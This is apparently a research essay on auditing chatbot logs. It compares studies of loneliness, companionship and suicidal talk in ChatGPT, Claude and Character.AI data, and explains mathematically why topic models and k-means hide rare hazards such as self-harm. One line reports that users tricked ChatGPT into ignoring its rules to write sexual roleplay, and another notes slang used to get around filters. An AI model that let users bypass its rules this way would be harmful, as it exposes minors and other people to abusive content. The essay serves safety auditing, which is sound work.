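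Toxic content, meaning violent, harmful or sexual material, appeared in 55% of the lonely conversations, compared with 20% of the whole sample. The target was a minor in 33% of the toxic material from lonely conversations and in 20% of the toxic material overall. Women were the target in about half of the toxic material in both groups. Much of it was sexual roleplay or fiction, sometimes written after the user had tricked ChatGPT into ignoring its rules. Other users were hostile to ChatGPT, which did not retaliate. One user asked for code for an anti-piracy screen and was soon sending death threats, and another hostile exchange ran to 67 turns.

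This does not show that lonely people are more than twice as likely to be abusive. De Wynter suggests that GPT-4o may have marked sexual content as lonely because the prompt's definition refers to unfulfilled relationships, which would increase the share of erotica in the conversations labelled lonely. WildChat's users were also anonymous, which may have attracted people with something to hide.

De Wynter filtered the sample for loneliness, read the first 500 lonely conversations that were not about tasks, and found five that dealt explicitly with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT usually recommended professional help, and in one case relaxation techniques and exercise. De Wynter saw it give a suicide hotline number in only one conversation. If suicidal thoughts were equally common in the remaining lonely conversations of this kind, there would be about 16 such cases in the whole sample, or one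 in 5,000 conversations.

### The companies' own samples

OpenAI and Anthropic can sample their users directly, without depending on who posts on Reddit or donates chats. OpenAI announced a study of consumer use with the economist David Deming in *How people are using ChatGPT*. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes the sample as 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults between May 2024 and July 2025. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and requests for information 21.3%.

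United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and roleplay at 0.4%. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, so coding isn't the leading use of every general assistant. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 48 million. The relationships category would include a happily married person asking what to write in an anniversary card, so it doesn't measure loneliness. OpenAI's separate estimate of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, covered in a later section, concerns something narrower still.

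Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked specifically for emotional use. It started with about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations from free and Pro accounts. It excluded requests to create content, such as stories and fictional dialogues, and kept what it called affective conversations, in which someone talks to Claude personally out of an emotional or psychological need. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, most of them about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

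The researchers then used Clio to cluster the affective conversations, and persistent loneliness was among the topics that people brought to Claude for companionship. Some coaching and counselling conversations also turned into companionship as they grew longer. Loneliness, at least when people state it openly, is therefore a minority theme within a very small category.

Broader definitions produce larger shares, even for the same product. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports another Anthropic analysis, in which about 6% of one million Claude conversations sought personal advice. That category includes health, careers and money. Relationships made up 12% of it, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

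### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Who is in the collection | Method | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasson | People posting about chatbot addiction | Hand coding | Posts | 26% mention loneliness |
| Zhu and colleagues | Members of two forums about AI harms | Language models, one theme per post | Posts | 14.9% addiction, dependency and relational displacement |
| Zhang and colleagues | American adults on Character.AI | Survey | Users | 11.8% mainly seek companionship |
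| Zhang and colleagues | The 237 who donated chats | TopicGPT | Sessions | 80.3% emotional and social support |
| De Wynter | Anonymous users of ChatGPT's models | GPT-4o labels | Conversations | 2.9% lonely |
| OpenAI | Adults with consumer accounts | Automated classification | Messages | 1.9% relationships and personal reflection |
| Anthropic | Free and Pro users of Claude | Automated classification, then Clio | Conversations | 2.9% affective; under 0.5% companionship and roleplay |

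Only Kasson and de Wynter counted loneliness itself, but the broad pattern is believable. Emotional need is prominent where people seek companionship or discuss their dependence on chatbots, and it is a small part of what people bring to general assistants, which they mostly use for writing, answers and practical help.

It does not take a very strong selection effect to produce this pattern. Suppose a text about loneliness is r times as likely as any other text to end up in a collection. If its share was p before the selection, its share afterwards is

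pr / (pr + 1 − p)

An r of 12 is enough to raise de Wynter's 2.9% to Kasson's 26%. The 2.9% is only an illustrative starting point, because it is a share of conversations, not posts. But a twelvefold difference seems quite possible in forums whose members came to talk about their attachment to chatbots. People who report harm from the companion app Replika select themselves in a similar way.

The same selection would still leave a rare hazard rare. If suicidal thoughts occur in one conversation in 5,000 and r is again 12, their share rises from 0.02% to 0.24%. A collection can therefore include many lonely people and still contain too few conversations about suicide to form a topic.

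Some of the figures in the table are not comparable. De Wynter and Anthropic both found 2.9%, but the match is a coincidence, so neither figure supports the other. De Wynter's figure is based on a model's judgement that a user lacks fulfilling relationships, and it includes many requests for sexual fiction. Anthropic's is the share of personal conversations about emotional needs, after Anthropic had removed fiction.

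Different definitions also explain part of the gap between Character.AI's 80.3% and Claude's 0.5%. An emotional scene between two invented characters can count as support in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, while Anthropic would have removed it as content creation if the user had asked for it as a story. The products also differ, since Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay. The company warns that its results may not apply to platforms built for companionship.

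When emotional conversations are longer than average, they make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. De Wynter's non-toxic lonely conversations averaged 12 turns, compared with 5 for the whole sample. If all the lonely conversations were that long, 2.9% of conversations would make up about 7% of turns. OpenAI's 1.9% of messages could therefore correspond to less than 1.9% of conversations, so these numbers are not a safe basis for ranking ChatGPT against Claude.

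Unlike a single conversation, a Reddit post may sum up months of chatbot use. Someone who mentioned loneliness in two of a thousand conversations might write one post that is mostly about being lonely. Conversation logs instead give too much weight to frequent users, such as someone who comes back every night, and Anthropic did no analysis by user.

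## A three-language test: why fitted models merge small themes

A topic model can fail to give a rare hazard its own topic even when the collection contains many examples of it. Lancichinetti and colleagues showed why with a toy corpus simple enough to analyse exactly. Every document is in English, French or Spanish, no word belongs to more than one language, and each language is a topic. A person could easily sort these documents by eye, but if English is common enough, LDA with three topics may split English into two topics and merge French and Spanish into one.

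This test is close to the best case for a topic model, because a rare language has its own vocabulary, as do the questions about a veterinary sedative.

### What merging loses and splitting gains

Fitting LDA means searching for the topics that maximise the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed words. Suppose each language has V equally common words and each document has L words. Under the correct model, every word has probability 1/V, so a document's log-likelihood, given its language, is −L ln V. If French and Spanish share one topic, it must cover 2V words, each with probability 1/(2V). The log-likelihood of every French or Spanish document then falls by L ln 2, or about 0.69 per word.

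The gain from splitting English is less obvious, since this English has no dialects. It comes from chance differences between documents. If each document has 100 words and the vocabulary has 1,000, the best split picks any seven English words and sorts the documents by whether they contain at least one of them. Just under half contain none. The "dialect" for these documents has only 993 words, so each word becomes slightly more probable, and the documents gain 100 × ln(1000/993), or 0.70, each. The other dialect uses the seven words about twice as often as ordinary English does, so its documents gain 0.26 on average. The mean gain over all English documents is 0.48.

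In general, if a share u of the English documents lacks the chosen words, and documents are long but the vocabulary is at least as large, the mean gain is close to

g = ln(u) × ln(1 − u)

This is largest when u is one half, which gives (ln 2)², or 0.480. When documents are much longer than the vocabulary, every document contains every word many times, and dialects can differ only in the proportions of words they use. The gain then falls to 1/π, or 0.318. According to the paper's supplement, g lies between these values for almost any setting, and is 0.476 for documents of 10 words with a vocabulary of 20. Chat messages are short compared with their users' vocabulary, so the upper value is more relevant.

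The gain per English document therefore hardly depends on length, while the loss per French or Spanish document grows with every word. If French and Spanish together make up a share f of the documents, the wrong model has the higher likelihood when (1 − f) × g exceeds f × L ln 2, that is, when f is below

f = g / (g + L ln 2)

| Words per document | Critical share, g = 1/π | Critical share, g = (ln 2)² |
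|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 12 | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.46% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.046% | 0.069% |

*Combined share of documents in the two small languages below which merging them raises the likelihood.*

With 10-word documents, a perfect search for the most likely model would return the wrong one whenever English exceeded about 94% of the corpus. More documents would not help, because the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the number of documents.

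Real collections have more than three themes, and the largest is rarely 94% of the total. If the largest theme has share F, the critical share becomes F × g / (L ln 2). For SimSimi's 12-word blocks, where the largest topic has a 12.4% share, the critical share is about 0.7% for two small themes combined.

A rare hazard may also have no equally rare partner. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in 5,000, the next smallest theme has 2% of conversations, and the largest has 30%. Merging themes with shares r and R loses, per word,

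r ln((r + R)/r) + R ln((r + R)/R)

For these figures, merging the hazard with its neighbour loses 0.00112 per word, averaged over all conversations. At 100 words per conversation the loss is 0.11, which is less than the 0.14 gained by splitting the largest theme, so the fitted model merges the hazard with its neighbour. Above about 130 words the loss exceeds the gain, and the hazard keeps its own topic. The loss is larger than it would be if the neighbour were equally small, because the merged topic gives the hazard's words a very low probability. But the calculation also assumes that the two themes share no words, and any overlap would reduce the loss.

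### Longer documents and a different prior

In theory, using longer documents is one of two ways to avoid this problem. When the combined share is 0.1%, documents of about 700 words are enough to make the correct model the more likely one.

The other is to change the prior, the assumption about topic shares that LDA starts from. A symmetric prior uses the same α for every topic. In the toy corpus, this amounts to assuming that all the languages are equally common, so dividing English carries no extra penalty. An asymmetric prior lets α vary and can match the real shares. Each English document then has to be assigned to one of two half-sized dialects, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69. The better fit from splitting adds back at most about 0.48, so the correct model has the highest likelihood at any document length.

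Having the highest likelihood does not make a model easy to find. For long documents, Lancichinetti and colleagues give the ratio of the two log-likelihoods as

log-likelihood of wrong model / log-likelihood of correct model ≈ 1 − f ln 2 / ln V

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and f at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.9999. The formula does not include the number of documents, so adding more leaves the relative gap at 0.01%.

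This is a ratio of logarithms, so a small percentage can represent a large difference in likelihood. In a million documents of 1,000 words, a gap of 0.01% amounts to several hundred thousand units of log-likelihood. Anyone who had both finished models could easily tell which was better, but nobody has both. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, and it can get stuck at a model that no small step improves. To separate French from Spanish, it would first have to give up one of the English dialects, which would initially make the fit worse.

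Fitting can also get stuck at a great many wrong models. With 1,000 words per language, there are about 10^17 ways to pick seven English words, and about 10^300 ways to make a cruder split into halves, which fits nearly as well. In these experiments, LDA stopped when a step improved the log-likelihood by less than one part in 100,000. For two themes with a combined share of 0.01%, the correct model's entire advantage is about that size.

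Length also stops helping once the large theme has real subdivisions. Suppose English makes up half the corpus and consists of documents about music and documents about science. Each subtopic uses 950 words, 900 of which they share. If the model is one topic short, it must merge either the two English subtopics or two of the other languages. With long documents, it merges the languages when their combined share is below

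share of English × (words special to each subtopic / words in each subtopic)

which here is 0.5 × 50/950, or 2.6%. Document length has dropped out, and an asymmetric prior gives the same limit. The subdivisions of a common theme can therefore displace two unrelated small themes even if the documents are very long. This seems the more realistic danger for chat logs, where programming alone can be divided into languages, tasks and error messages.

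### The tests with languages and journal abstracts

Lancichinetti and colleagues then tested LDA on two synthetic corpora, each with ten languages. In one, the languages were equally common. In the other, two languages had 30% of the documents each and the remaining eight had 5% each. Each document had 100 words, and they gave LDA the correct number of topics.

In a version with 5,000 documents and 1,000 equally common words per language, LDA found the correct model in about 20% of runs when the languages had equal shares and about 2% when they did not. In the unequal case, the two smaller languages had 5% each, far above the critical size of about 0.2% combined, so the correct model had the highest likelihood but the search usually missed it. LDA performed extremely well in a related test where it started from the correct answer, but an analyst with unlabelled chat logs has no such starting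 point.

An asymmetric prior, fitted with a different search method, improved the results. It still had trouble when the languages were unequal and there were many documents, as is usual with chat logs.

Results on real text were similar. The researchers collected 23,838 titles and abstracts from six journals in different fields and treated each journal as a topic. Given the correct number of topics, LDA split big journals and merged small ones. Its accuracy was 70%, on a scale where 0% is no better than random and 100% is a perfect match. In one typical error, it split the biology journal *Cell* and merged *Schizophrenia Bulletin* with the *American Economic Review*. The likelihood of this arrangement was very close to that of the correct one. A person reading the top words would probably notice a topic that mixed psychiatry with economics, but might well miss a few dozen unusual conversations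 in a topic of thousands.

Repeated runs on the same abstracts also gave different results. Reproducibility, measured on the same scale, was 70% with six topics. A hazard might have its own topic in one run and none in the next. A published topic list from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a small theme is absent from the data.

### How much text a topic needs

The toy corpus explains which model has the highest likelihood, but not how quickly estimates improve with more data. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Limiting Factors of Topic Modeling via Posterior Contraction Analysis*, proved limits on the error. If the number of topics is correct, or the topics are known to be well separated, the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

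( ln D/D + ln L/L + ln L/D )^(1/2)

where D is the number of documents and L their length. The measure of error is the distance between the true and estimated topics for the worst match, so a single badly estimated topic is enough to make it large. The formula has a separate term for length, and no number of documents can offset it. Tang and colleagues accordingly expect poor results from very short texts, even from a huge collection of them. When they tested tweets, they joined everything a user had posted into one long document.

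Joining each user's messages into one document would lower the critical shares in the table above, but each document would mix more subjects. It would also require user identifiers, which researchers often lack for good reasons.

Fitting too many topics makes the guarantee much weaker. If the analyst sets the number of topics, K, too high and cannot assume that the topics are well separated, the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/(2(K − 1)). With the correct number, halving the error takes about four times as much data, ignoring the logarithms. If K is 10 and that is too high, guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 260,000 times as much. These are worst-case limits, but Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. When they fitted ten topics to texts generated from three, the error fell much more slowly as they added documents.

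Newer results are more encouraging. *Dirichlet Moment Tensors and the Correspondence Between Admixture and Mixture of Product* (Do, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proves that with too many topics, halving the error takes about 16 times as many documents. The documents need only a fixed minimum length, which can be as low as four words if no topic is a blend of the others, so short texts can be enough in principle. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows the sum of the α values. It also uses a different measure of error, the square root of an average in which each topic's squared error is weighted by the topic's share. If the only topic that is wrong has a share of 0.1%, this measure is at most about 3% of that topic's own error. The guarantee therefore puts only a loose limit on errors in the rare topics an auditor would care about.

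The practical advice in the 2014 paper has a similar gap. Tang and colleagues found that a few thousand documents from a much larger collection gave comparable topics, with diminishing returns from adding more. They judged the topics from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and Twitter by a coherence score averaged over all topics, which would barely change if one small theme were lost. A sample of 10,000 conversations would reveal the common subjects well, but it would contain, on average, only 0.1 cases of a hazard that occurs in one conversation in 100,000.

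### The same trade-off in k-means

Switching from words to embeddings does not remove the problem if the next step is k-means, which searches for clusters that minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres. Suppose an analyst allows three clusters, and the data contain one large, bell-shaped group of N points, with variance σ² along some direction, and two small groups of n points each, a distance d apart.

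Cutting the large group through its middle moves the two new centres to σ√(2/π) on either side of the old one. This lowers the sum by N × 2σ²/π. Merging the small groups puts one centre halfway between them, so each of the 2n points is d/2 further away in that direction, which raises the sum by 2n × (d/2)², or nd²/2. Merging therefore pays when

n/N < (4/π) × (σ²/d²)

If the small groups are 10 standard deviations apart, a gap that would be obvious on a plot, k-means still merges them when each is smaller than 1.3% of the large group. At 20 standard deviations the limit is 0.3%. The limit is half as high for a single small group next to a much bigger neighbour, because absorbing it adds about nd² to the total squared error. Even so, a group one five-thousandth the size of the large one would have to be 56 standard deviations from its neighbour to keep its own cluster.

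That is less hopeless than it sounds, because σ measures the spread along only one direction. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a group's overall width can be many times its spread along any one of them.

This tendency is called the "uniform effect" because it pushes k-means towards clusters of similar size. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) traces it to the same sum of squares and illustrates it with a data set in which the centres crowd into the large group. *Clustering* (2018) describes how k-means can split a dense cloud of points while putting distant points in the same cluster. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) reports that, in image collections, k-means puts most centres near common classes and only a few near rare ones.

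K-means can also give different answers from different starting points. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman (2025), in *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, proved an extreme version of this for two clusters. With enough noise and enough dimensions, k-means leaves almost any initial division of the points unchanged. Each point pulls the centre of its own cluster slightly towards itself, and in very many dimensions this pull outweighs the real difference between the groups. The number of dimensions the proof requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so the result is not a direct concern for large chat logs. It could matter when an analyst sets aside a few dozen unusual conversations and wants to divide them further.

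This derivation does not apply to HDBSCAN, which does not minimise a sum of squares with a fixed number of centres. HDBSCAN's obstacle to separating small themes is its minimum cluster size.

### Raising the number of topics

A larger K helps, up to a point. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows k-means applied to three groups of very different sizes. It gets the groups wrong when K is 3, the true number, but when K is 6 it finds both small groups and splits the large one into four. LDA gave a similar result on the journal abstracts. The usual procedure for choosing K, which tests the fit on held-out documents, gave 20 to 30 topics instead of six, and at that setting the small journals had their own topics while the large ones were each split into several.

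In many dimensions, cutting a large group in one direction barely changes its spread in the others. If the group is already in j equal pieces, splitting one of them therefore gains only 1/j as much as the first cut did. By this estimate, two small groups separate once j exceeds (4/π) × (σ²/d²) × (N/n), where N is the number of points in the large group, σ is its standard deviation in each direction, n is the number of points in each small group, and d is the distance between the small groups' centres.

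| Size of each small group relative to the large one | Pieces needed, groups 5σ apart | Pieces needed, groups 10σ apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 509 | 127 |
| 0.001% | 5,093 | 1,273 |

These figures are rough, since real groups are neither bell-shaped nor equally spread in all directions. But they show that an analyst may have to read a thousand labels for fragments of one ordinary subject to see two rare groups separately. If the analyst then merges the fragments to get a readable list, the rare groups may be merged too.

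A very large K does not guarantee fine divisions everywhere, either. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) used k-means to divide a large collection of web images into 50,000 clusters. The average cluster had about 12,000 images, but some had more than a million and others fewer than 1,000, so the uniform effect is evidently only a tendency. Very compact groups, such as near-identical images, have little variance for a split to remove, which may be why some clusters stayed so large. Thousands of copies of one prompt template could form a similar block in a chat log. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) rejected plain k-means as "sub-optimal" for drawing a balanced sample from such collections. They instead applied k-means repeatedly, each time to the centres from the previous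 round.

Adding topics to LDA does not necessarily help it find small themes. Lancichinetti and colleagues started LDA from the correct 20 topics of a synthetic corpus and added four tiny ones, each consisting of a single random word. LDA enlarged these four, which raised the likelihood but made the topics less accurate. Reproducibility on the journal abstracts also fell, from 70% with six topics to 55% with the larger number. Raising K to find a rare theme therefore produces a longer list of topics that varies more between runs.

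Small topics can also be missed because nobody reads them. According to Do and colleagues, surplus topics either end up close to a true topic that another fitted topic already matches, or shrink to a negligible share. They note that users typically fit a large number of topics and look only at the most "popular" ones. This is a sensible way to avoid surplus topics, but it also misses any small topic that is real. Analysts could instead read the smallest topics first, but they would have to sort through noise and fit the model several times to learn which topics recur.

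## Topic models changed to find rare themes

Besides raising the number of topics, an analyst can change the model or the way it learns. Some of these changes don't require the analyst to guess what the hazard is, but the most widely used one, adding seed words, requires the analyst to name the hazard first.

### Topics fitted to a network of words

LDA has trouble finding small themes, partly because few documents contain them. In *Word Network Topic Model*, Zuo, Zhao and Xu (2014) therefore fit topics to words instead of documents. They slide a ten-word window along each text and link any two different words that appear in it together, strengthening the link each time. For each word in the vocabulary, they then create an artificial document that lists the words linked to it, repeating the strongly linked ones, and run ordinary LDA on these documents. To find the topics of a real text, they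 average the topic mixtures of its words.

A theme that appears in only 30 posts may have 60 characteristic words, and so 60 lists. A theme with 30,000 posts does not have a thousand times as many characteristic words, so the two themes are less unequal in lists than in posts. The lists are also long, which makes LDA less likely to merge small themes. One occurrence of a word can fall into ten windows with nine neighbours in each, adding 90 entries to its list, although a later weighting step shortens the lists to about a ninth of their length or less on average. Frequency still matters somewhat, because common words have longer lists.

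To test the method, Zuo and colleagues took 10,000 posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, all written before Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared. They added between 10 and 100 posts about the flight and fitted each model ten times. With 30 or more added posts, the word network always produced a topic with "MH370" among its top 20 words, while LDA needed 50 to do the same. LDA's MH370 topics also included more words from the other posts. With 50 added posts, eight of the top 15 words in its best MH370 topic never occurred in those 50 posts, compared with four for the word network.

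This is an improvement, but the test was fairly easy. The posts concerned a single event with an unmistakable name, and the researchers knew to search for it. An analyst who had never heard of the flight would have had to notice its name while reading 100 topics.

A second test used five classes of news articles. The researchers kept 1,000 articles in each of four classes, cut the class about cars to 40, and trained a classifier on the topic mixtures. The classifier's precision on car articles was 85% with the word network and 72% with LDA. With several hundred car articles, LDA was about as precise as the word network.

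Routine text cleaning can undo the benefit by removing rare words. In another experiment, on 189,223 Weibo posts, Zuo and colleagues removed every word that occurred fewer than 20 times. If the words that identify a hazard had each occurred 15 times, this step would have deleted them before the model ran.

### Better on rare topics, worse on common ones

In the original network, two common words can have a strong link simply because both are everywhere. Ma, Du and colleagues (2022), in *A Rare Topic Discovery Model for Short Texts*, replaced the count with a measure of how far a pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance:

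link between x and y = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

They delete the link if the result is zero or negative. Suppose "want" and "know" each appear in 10% of windows and together in 1.5%. Chance would give 1%, so the link is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Now suppose the name of a veterinary sedative and the word "vet" each appear in 0.01% of windows and together in 0.005%. That is 5,000 times what chance would give, so the link is ln 5,000, or 8.5. The rare pair's link is 21 times as strong, even though the common pair occurs 300 times as often.

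The researchers built an unbalanced collection of 1,280 web search snippets, with 300 from each of four subjects and 20 from each of four others. They measured purity, the share of texts whose true subject is the most common one in their fitted topic.

| Model | Purity, rare subjects | Purity, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.750 | 0.703 |
| Word Network Topic Model | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| 2022 rare-topic model | 0.963 | 0.686 |

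On the 80 rare snippets, the new model got about 77 right and LDA about 60. The original word network did slightly worse than LDA here, so it does not always beat LDA on rare themes. The new model's loss over all subjects was small here but larger on three ordinary collections that the researchers had not rebalanced, where its purity was 7 to 12 percentage points below LDA's. Strengthening the links between rare words throws away information about common ones.

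A follow-up with nearly the same method found a much smaller benefit. *Topic Model Based on Co-occurrence Word Networks for Unbalanced Short Text Datasets* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) divided the topics of three existing collections into scarce and abundant ones. On the scarce topics, the method's average purity was 83.5%, compared with 82.2% for LDA, a difference mostly within the variation between runs. On the abundant topics, it was 78.0%, compared with 82.7% for LDA. The 2022 result may therefore depend a good deal on the particular 80 snippets.

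These scores also ignore cases where scarce and abundant texts share a fitted topic, which is the error that matters most to an auditor. On the web snippets in the 2023 study, LDA had a purity of 92.3% on scarce topics, 73.2% on abundant ones and 69.6% on everything together. The combined score can be lower than both separate scores only if the separate scores leave out this error. A model could therefore score perfectly on the scarce topics while merging each of them into a different large topic. The 2022 paper does not explain how the rare snippets were scored, but its 0.963 may have the same weakness.

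Auditors looking for rare hazards can usually accept a model that is less accurate on common themes, such as one that confuses recipes with restaurant recommendations. It makes sense for them to fit an ordinary model to map the conversations overall and a rare-topic model to search for hazards, but they should not report the second model's topic sizes as estimates of prevalence.

### Drawing dissimilar documents together

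With a large collection, LDA usually learns from a small random batch of documents at a time and adjusts its topics after each batch. Most batches contain no rare documents at all. Zhang, Kjellström and Mandt (2017), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Mini-Batch Diversification*, kept the model and changed how they drew the batches. They made the probability of a batch proportional to the determinant of a table that records how similar its documents are to one another. For two documents with similarity s, on a scale where a document's similarity to itself is 1, the determinant is

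1 − s²

A pair with similarity 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with similarity 0.1 scores 0.99, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be in the same batch. The method therefore selects documents unlike most others more often. Zhang and colleagues proved that this amounts to training on a collection in which each document is weighted in proportion to its chance of selection. This reweighting doesn't require anyone to label the documents.

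They tested it on a synthetic collection with five topics. The first 300 documents were mainly about topics 1 and 2, another 50 were about topics 2, 3 and 4, and the last 10 were about topics 4 and 5. Ordinary training recovered the first three topics and a version of the fourth that included words from the fifth. It did not recover topic 5, and instead produced a second copy of topic 1. This is the same mistake as splitting English and merging French with Spanish. With diversified batches, LDA recovered all five topics.

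Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on real news. They fitted 30 topics to Reuters articles from eight classes of very unequal size, then trained a classifier on the topic mixtures. The method raised accuracy averaged over the classes from 82.1% to 87.2%, largely by improving accuracy on small classes such as grain and shipping. Accuracy over all articles also rose slightly, from 94.1% to 94.7%. Drawing the batches increased computing time by about a tenth.

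The Reuters batches held 80 documents, far more than the number of classes. Chat logs contain many more themes, which could remove most of the benefit. In an idealised case, documents in the same group count as identical and documents in different groups have nothing in common, so a batch can contain at most one document from each group. If there are more groups than places in the batch, the probability of choosing a particular set of groups is proportional to the product of their sizes, so larger groups are still more likely to be included.

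| Common groups in a million conversations | Batch size | Hazard's share of the training documents |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 80 | 80 | 0.075% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.0011% |

*A hazard with ten conversations, which is 0.001% of the collection. The common groups are of equal size.*

When the batch has a place for every group, the hazard's share rises more than a thousandfold. With 1,000 common groups and 80 places, the gain almost disappears. Real similarities vary by degree, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that an analyst would need very large batches. The computation needed to draw a batch by the standard method grows with the cube of the batch's size.

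Dissimilar conversations are also not necessarily dangerous. Garbled text and pasted computer code would get extra weight too. If similarity is measured by shared words, as it was in these tests, a job application with one despairing sentence would get no extra weight because it looks much like other job applications.

### Seed words and how common a topic is

An analyst who knows which theme to look for can list some of its words. *Seed-Guided Topic Discovery with Out-of-Vocabulary Seeds* (2022) describes seeded LDA as making the listed words more likely to belong to the chosen topic, and documents that contain them more likely to draw on that topic. One way to do this is to change the prior on the words. *Using Variational Inference and MapReduce to Scale Topic Modeling* (2011) gave each listed word a prior weight of 10 in its topic and every other word 0.01. The weights act like word counts,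 so the topic starts out as if each listed word had already appeared in it ten times.

Related methods can bring out a theme that larger themes would otherwise hide. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016) reports that tying expert vocabulary to one topic usually made that topic more coherent in disaster-relief articles and clinical notes, and that it modestly improved document classification based on the topics.

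*Distributed Asymmetric Allocation* (Watanabe, 2025) attributes seeded LDA's failure to identify highly specific topics to the fact that seed words don't indicate how common a topic is. An analyst may list 20 words for a narrow subject because it has a rich vocabulary, and 12 for a subject that fills half the collection. Unless the analyst changes the prior on topic shares, the model still assumes that all topics are equally common. A short sentence contains too few words to correct that assumption, so small topics fill up with material from large ones.

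Watanabe's model starts with equal α values and adjusts them during training. Whenever a word moves from one topic to another, a small amount of α moves with it, so the total stays constant. A setting limits how far any α can fall. At 0.3, for example, no α can drop below 70% of its starting value.

The test used 444,206 sentences from speeches at the United Nations General Assembly, with seed words for six of the eight topics. Sentences averaged 12.8 words, close to the length of SimSimi's conversation blocks. Watanabe scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. Adjusting the α values raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.68 when the model also let the topics of one sentence influence those of the next. Without this second feature, the adjustment made little or no difference.

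The F1 score for democracy, the rarest topic at 3.6% of the test sentences, rose by 0.09. The score for security, the most common at 43.3%, rose by 0.15. The model therefore helped with infrequent topics but did not mainly benefit them. When Watanabe allowed a much larger adjustment, security grew to cover 79% of the collection.

The adjustment is also too mild for a rare hazard. In the fitted model, the α for security was only 1.7 times that for democracy, although security was 12 times as common in the test sentences. At the recommended limit, a hazard's α could fall only from 0.5 to 0.35, out of a total of 4 for the eight topics. The model's prior would still assign the hazard nearly 9% of the words in a typical message. If the hazard occurs in only one conversation in 5,000, a prior that high is likely to produce a great many false alarms.

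Ebrahimi and Peltonen (2025), in *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics*, describe a method that needs less input from the analyst, only one seed list for a whole area such as mental health. It divides a table of word counts into topics and topic shares. The listed words must make up at least 40% of each topic in that area, but the method divides them among the topics automatically. They tested it on 500 Finnish YouTube comments, after inserting four words from one of 18 mental-health themes into about a tenth of the comments. It matched the inserted themes better than 11 other methods, some of which mostly returned the seed words. The test suits methods that use word lists, because the hidden themes consisted of inserted words.

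They also fitted the model to about three million real comments. One resulting topic has "sad", "suicide", "suffering" and "die" among its top words. Nobody had labelled these comments, so the share of suicidal comments that the topic missed is unknown.

### Seed words for self-harm

Suppose an auditor wants to find self-harm in a chat log and lists four words: "suicide", "suicidal", "self-harm" and "cutting". The vocabulary has 1,000 words and, as above, the self-harm topic's prior weights are 10 for each listed word and 0.01 for every other word. Before the model is fitted, the self-harm topic gives each listed word a probability of 10/49.96, or 20%, and every other word 0.02%. An ordinary topic gives every word 0.1%. A listed word is therefore 200 times as likely under the self-harm topic as under an ordinary one, while any other word is one-fifth as likely.

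| Message | Listed word | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "I've felt suicidal since March" | suicidal | Self-harm topic |
| "I hope I don't wake up tomorrow" | None | Grouped with talk about sleep |
| "thinking about unaliving myself again" | None | Depends on the other words |
| "I keep cutting my fingers when I chop onions" | cutting | Self-harm topic, wrongly |

The auditor most needs help with the second and third messages. LDA can learn unlisted words if they occur alongside listed ones. Assigning "unaliving" to the self-harm topic once raises its count there from 0.01 to 1.01, about a hundredfold. But people use this slang in place of "suicide", often to get around filters, so the two words seldom appear in the same short message. A word network is more likely to connect them, because two words can have similar neighbours without ever occurring together.

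*Weakly Supervised Prototype Topic Model with Discriminative Seed Words* (2021) describes an earlier seeded model failing in the same two ways on two news articles about company takeovers. One article contained no seed word, so the model gave it equal prior weights for all ten categories, which provided no guidance. The other contained a seed word for an unrelated category, so the model gave that category nearly all the prior weight. Ebrahimi and Peltonen's method would be even stricter with the indirect messages, because a comment without any listed word can have a weight of at most one billionth on each mental-health topic.

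A longer list helps, but vocabulary varies even among professionals. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) fitted BERTopic to emergency-department notes from two hospitals and found 74 topics at one and 30 at the other. Most of the topics concerned self-harm. Ten of the 74 had no close match at the other hospital, by a similarity threshold chosen as a rule of thumb. An auditor who drew up a list from the second hospital's notes could miss all ten, and chatbot users presumably vary more in their wording than triage nurses do.

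Language models can recognise indirect wording without a list of phrases. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used gpt-4o-mini to read the user's side of each conversation and distinguish passive self-harm, active self-harm, ambiguous cases, and talk of death or grief. A wish not to wake up would fit the passive category. This is classification rather than topic modelling, because someone had to define the categories first.

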